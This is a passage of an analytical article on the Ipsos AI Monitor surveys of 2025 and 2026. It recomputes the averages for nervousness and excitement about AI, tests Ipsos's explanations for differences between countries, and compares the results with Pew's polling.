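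Its figure for nervousness is 52%, while Ipsos published 53%. This difference is easier to explain, since fewer than half of Chinese respondents were nervous and including them would lower the average slightly. The same chapter gives the rise in nervousness since 2024 as 2 points in one place and 3 in another. The 2-point rise is the increase from 50% to 52%, and the 3-point rise matches the difference between the averages Ipsos published, 50% and 53%.

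## The 2025 edition and what 2026 showed

Nervousness about AI dipped in 2024 and rose again in 2025. *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2025*, published that June, reported that on average across 30 countries, 53% of people were nervous about AI products, 52% were excited and 56% saw more benefits than drawbacks. In his introduction, "Why the hesitation?", Matt Carmichael looked for reasons some countries are much keener on AI than others. Many of the new questions, such as whether people would trust a brand less for using AI in its advertising, also served Ipsos's clients.

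### What changed since 2024

All 30 countries were also in the 2024 edition, so the two editions can be compared fairly just by removing China and New Zealand from the 2024 averages. The last column does this, using rounded national percentages.

| Statement (shortened) | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change in the 30 repeat countries, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 67% | 67% | +0.5 |
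| AI products will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3–5 years | 66% | 67% | +0.7 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 55% | 56% | +1.6 |
| I trust AI not to discriminate | 54% | 54% | +0.2 |
| AI products make me excited | 53% | 52% | +0.1 |
| I know which products and services use AI | 52% | 52% | +1.2 |
| AI products make me nervous | 50% | 53% | +2.0 |
| AI products have profoundly changed my daily life in the past 3–5 years | 50% | 53% | +3.0 |
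| I trust companies that use AI to protect my personal data | 47% | 48% | +0.3 |

Nervousness therefore rose by 2 points, from 50.5% to 52.5%, rather than the 3 points in the published averages. Excitement stayed at about 52%, and the published one-point drop came from China's departure and rounding.

Nervousness rose by an average of 2 points across 30 countries, which is more than the uncertainty of a little over one point, although Ipsos described it as "mostly flat". It rose in 18 countries and fell in ten. The largest increases were in India (14 points), Hungary (11), Chile (9) and Colombia (8). India's figure is suspect because it went from 58% to 51% to 65% in three editions with the same mix of face-to-face and online interviews. Without India, the average rise is 1.6 points.

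In the 29 countries that took part in all three editions, average nervousness was 51.5% in 2023, 50.4% in 2024 and 52.6% in 2025. That looks more like a plateau than the peak Carmichael had suggested a year earlier.

The share of people who said AI had already changed their daily lives rose the most, and belief in AI's benefits rose too. As in 2023, people became more nervous about AI without thinking worse of it overall.

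### Work and disinformation

Workers were much more hopeful about their own jobs than the public was about the job market. On average, 38% of workers expected AI to make their job better and 16% expected it to make their job worse, while 31% of all respondents expected a better job market and 35% a worse one. These expectations could both be right if AI improves most jobs but eliminates some, making it harder to find work. South Korea was the only country where more workers expected their job to get worse (28%) than better (18%).

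In 2025, 36% of workers thought AI was likely to replace their job within five years, the same share as in the two previous editions. The 2025 tables also correct the suspect 2024 figures for the United States, from 52% to 24%, and Turkey, from 63% to 38%.

On average, 40% expected AI to make disinformation worse and 29% expected it to make it better, but the optimists outnumbered the pessimists in 12 of the 30 countries. This contradicts Carmichael's statement that almost every country thinks AI will make disinformation worse. Thailand (51% to 21%) and India (49% to 19%) tied for the widest gap in favor of the optimists. Canada and Hungary were the most pessimistic, with 60% in each expecting AI to make disinformation worse. In a separate version of the report for New Zealand, Ipsos (2025) put the figure there at 58%.

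### The questions for brands

Carmichael summed up the edition as "mixed signals for brands". The clearest signal was about disclosure, with an average of 79% agreeing that products and services using AI should have to disclose it and 14% disagreeing. Agreement ranged from 66% in Japan to 91% in Indonesia, a narrower range than the 31% to 80% for excitement. But respondents could agree without giving anything up, and the statement doesn't define what counts as using AI, so a rule broad enough to cover every spam filter might be less popular.

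People also preferred content made by humans, by an average of 71% for news photographs, 70% for online news, 67% for films, 62% for advertising and 60% for marketing websites. India was the only country where fewer than half preferred human work in all five categories, and even there more people chose humans than AI. In Indonesia, 80% of people were excited about AI products, but 69% preferred films made by humans.

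Ipsos then asked whether wider use of AI for four tasks would make people trust the companies involved more, less or the same.

| Use of AI | Trust more | Same | Trust less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing product images | 34% | 38% | 27% |
| Writing product descriptions or instructions | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Creating images or video for advertising | 30% | 38% | 31% |
| Writing product reviews | 29% | 36% | 35% |

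Ipsos concluded from this that brands would lose about as much trust as they gained. That is roughly true of the averages but would be poor advice for a company in almost any single country. If a company used AI-enhanced product images, 70% of Thais would trust it more and 9% would trust it less, compared with 20% and 49% of Australians. If it used AI-written reviews, 12% of Canadians would trust it more and 53% would trust it less.

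The last new set of questions covered ten tasks, from taking restaurant orders to screening job applicants. For each task, most people thought AI would probably come to do most of the work, with averages from 79% for online search results to 58% for sports contests between AI-generated players. Only 28% were uncomfortable with AI search results. People were most uncomfortable with AI's use in political advertisements, news stories, job screening and disinformation. Although 70% expected AI to write news stories, the same share preferred that humans write them.

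Ipsos worded one of the ten tasks as "targeting disinformation campaigns", which could mean either aiming disinformation at people or acting against those who spread it.

### Do economic hopes explain excitement?

Carmichael called economic outlook perhaps the most compelling reason for the differences between countries, noting that excitement about AI tends to be highest where people are most likely to expect it to improve their country's economy. The correlation between the two across the 30 countries is strong, at 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). In Thailand, 79% were excited and 54% expected a better economy, while in Canada the figures were 31% and 20%.

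South Korea and Turkey were exceptions. In South Korea, 69% were excited about AI, although only 29% expected it to help the economy. In Turkey, the figures were 67% and 31%. In the United States, about the same share as in South Korea (28%) expected AI to help the economy, but only 38% were excited.

A more basic objection is that excitement is almost as closely correlated with expecting AI to improve one's entertainment (0.83) or health (0.80) as with the economic answers. People in countries that like AI seem to expect it to improve most things, including the economy, so the economic answers may be another measure of enthusiasm rather than its cause.

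Sampling also inflates the correlation. The 11 countries most hopeful about the economy all have connected samples, except India, whose sample is urban. Among the 17 countries whose samples Ipsos considers representative, the correlation is only about 0.4. Some of that drop is expected, because those countries differ less from one another.

### Does distrust of regulators explain nervousness?

Carmichael's other main explanation was trust in government. On average, 54% of respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, ranging from 81% in Singapore to 31% in the United States. He thought the low American figure could explain some of the nervousness there, which stood at 64%.

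It might, but the pattern does not hold elsewhere. Japan had almost the same level of trust as the United States (32%) and the least nervousness of any country (29%). Singapore had the most trust but was more nervous than average (58%). Across all 30 countries, the correlation between trust in regulation and nervousness is effectively zero (0.04), and leaving out Japan only moves it to about −0.15. Trust does correlate with excitement (0.71), so Carmichael was right that many of the most excited countries also trust their governments on AI.

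Ipsos also compared this 54% with the 48% who trust that companies using AI will protect their data, and reported that people trust governments more than companies. But the two questions are about different tasks, and the order was reversed in Hungary, where 55% trusted companies with their data and 33% trusted the government to regulate AI.

Ipsos's American office has since offered two further explanations. *Why do we worry so much about AI?* suggests that the harms people fear, such as lost privacy, feel close and personal, while benefits such as new medical treatments feel distant. Ipsos found some support for this among Americans but asked no one else, so it is unclear whether the harms feel more distant to South Koreans.

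Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, based on the 2026 edition, reports that Americans were the most likely of any nationality to expect AI to make their economy worse. It attributes this to widespread distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy is rigged for the rich. This explanation is plausible, but the report's charts don't compare Americans who hold this belief with those who don't.

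### Countries and individuals

Even a perfect correlation between countries would not show that individuals who expect AI to help the economy are more excited about it than those who don't. Suppose that in one country 50 people in 100 expect AI to help the economy and 80 are excited about it, while in another the figures are 20 and 40. In the first country, 40 of the 50 hopeful people and 40 of the other 50 could be excited, which is 80% of each group. In the second, it could be 8 of the 20 hopeful people and 32 of the other 80, which is 40% of each group. Hopeful people would then be no more likely to be excited than others in either country, and something else would have to explain the gap between the countries, such as the news people see or how readily they agree with survey statements.

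To test the explanations properly, Ipsos would need to compare people within each country. Pew Research Center did this for trust in regulation in its spring 2025 survey of 25 countries. In 19 of them, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it effectively than people who were more concerned than excited. This was true in Japan, where 52% of those who were mainly excited trusted their country, compared with 32% of those who were mainly concerned. Japan is therefore an exception to Ipsos's explanation when compared with other countries, but people within Japan follow the pattern Pew found in most of the countries it surveyed.

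Pew could not check the United States, Carmichael's example, because it had asked Americans the two questions in separate surveys. Its result also doesn't show which attitude comes first. People who like AI may worry less about who regulates it. Trust also depends on who is in power, since supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most of the countries. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

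### Why Pew found more concern

Pew's main result was much more negative than Ipsos's. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Around the same time, Ipsos had found almost equal levels of excitement and nervousness.

The choice of countries explains little of the difference between the Ipsos and Pew results. Pew included Greece, where 47% were more concerned than excited and 10% more excited than concerned, and left out Thailand and Malaysia, two of the three most excited countries in the Ipsos poll. But in the 21 countries that both organisations covered, Ipsos's averages are still 51% nervous and 50% excited, while Pew's are 35% more concerned than excited and 15% more excited than concerned.

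The form of the question probably matters more. Imagine 100 people, of whom 15 are only excited, 15 are only nervous, 35 are both and 35 are neither. Ipsos, which asks about each feeling separately, would report 50% excited and 50% nervous. Pew would ask the same people to weigh one feeling against the other. If 20 of the 35 who feel both are more nervous than excited, and the rest of the "both" and "neither" groups answer "equally", Pew would report 35% more concerned than excited and 15% more excited than concerned. These are Pew's actual averages. The real overlap may be different, but the example shows that both results can be correct.

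The questions also differ in subject. "Products and services" may make respondents think of a useful app, while the "increased use" of AI in daily life may make them think of a change happening to society whether they like it or not.

Sampling could add to the gap, because Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited, and Ipsos reaches nearly all of its respondents over the internet. But sampling can't explain the whole gap, because nearly all of Pew's American respondents also answered online, although Pew had recruited them at random by address, and only 10% were mainly excited.

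In both polls, Americans, Australians and Canadians were among the most uneasy about AI. Otherwise the two rankings differ considerably, and the correlation between nervousness in Ipsos's poll and concern in Pew's is only about 0.3. Italians were among the most concerned in Pew's survey but less nervous than average in Ipsos's. India was the second most nervous country in Ipsos's poll, but only 19% of Indians told Pew they were mainly concerned, and 26% gave no answer. A country's place in either ranking depends heavily on how the pollster asked the question.

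### The 2026 edition

Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults in 32 countries for the next edition, between 20 March and 3 April 2026. On average, 50% were nervous and 51% were excited, so excitement was ahead for the first time since 2024. Excitement still fell by about two points in the 28 countries surveyed in both years, but China's return to the survey helped limit the fall in the published average to one point.

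Including China also makes the fall in nervousness from 53% to 50% look larger. If Chinese respondents were about as nervous as in 2024 (34%), their inclusion alone would lower the average by about half a point.

Ipsos asked some new questions about the use of AI. An average of 62% of workers said it had saved them time at work in the past 12 months, including 70% of those on higher incomes and 54% of those on lower ones. Among all respondents, 49% thought AI's potential benefits outweighed its environmental costs, and 39% disagreed. Forty-six percent said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers.

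Ipsos headlined its web announcement "Wonder vs. Worry Divide Deepens", but wrote below it that attitudes "haven't shifted much" since the jump between the 2022 and 2023 editions. The figures support the second claim. Excitement and nervousness both fell between 2025 and 2026, and were one point apart in both years. Excitement also varied only slightly more between countries, with the standard deviation across the 28 repeat countries rising from 14.5 to 15.2 points.

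Excitement is a partial exception to the claim of stability. It has fallen by about three and a half points since 2023, based on the sum of the changes in repeat countries from one edition to the next. No single year's decline was large, and the published averages of 54%, 53%, 52% and 51% show a slightly smaller total fall.

Ipsos also said that it was "increasingly" the same people who felt both excited and nervous, but the announcement gives no figure for how many people agreed with both statements, in 2026 or earlier. Ipsos reported that people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous, at 52%, and also the most likely to be excited, at 56%. Based on those percentages, the share of people in this group who felt both could be anywhere from 8% to 52%.
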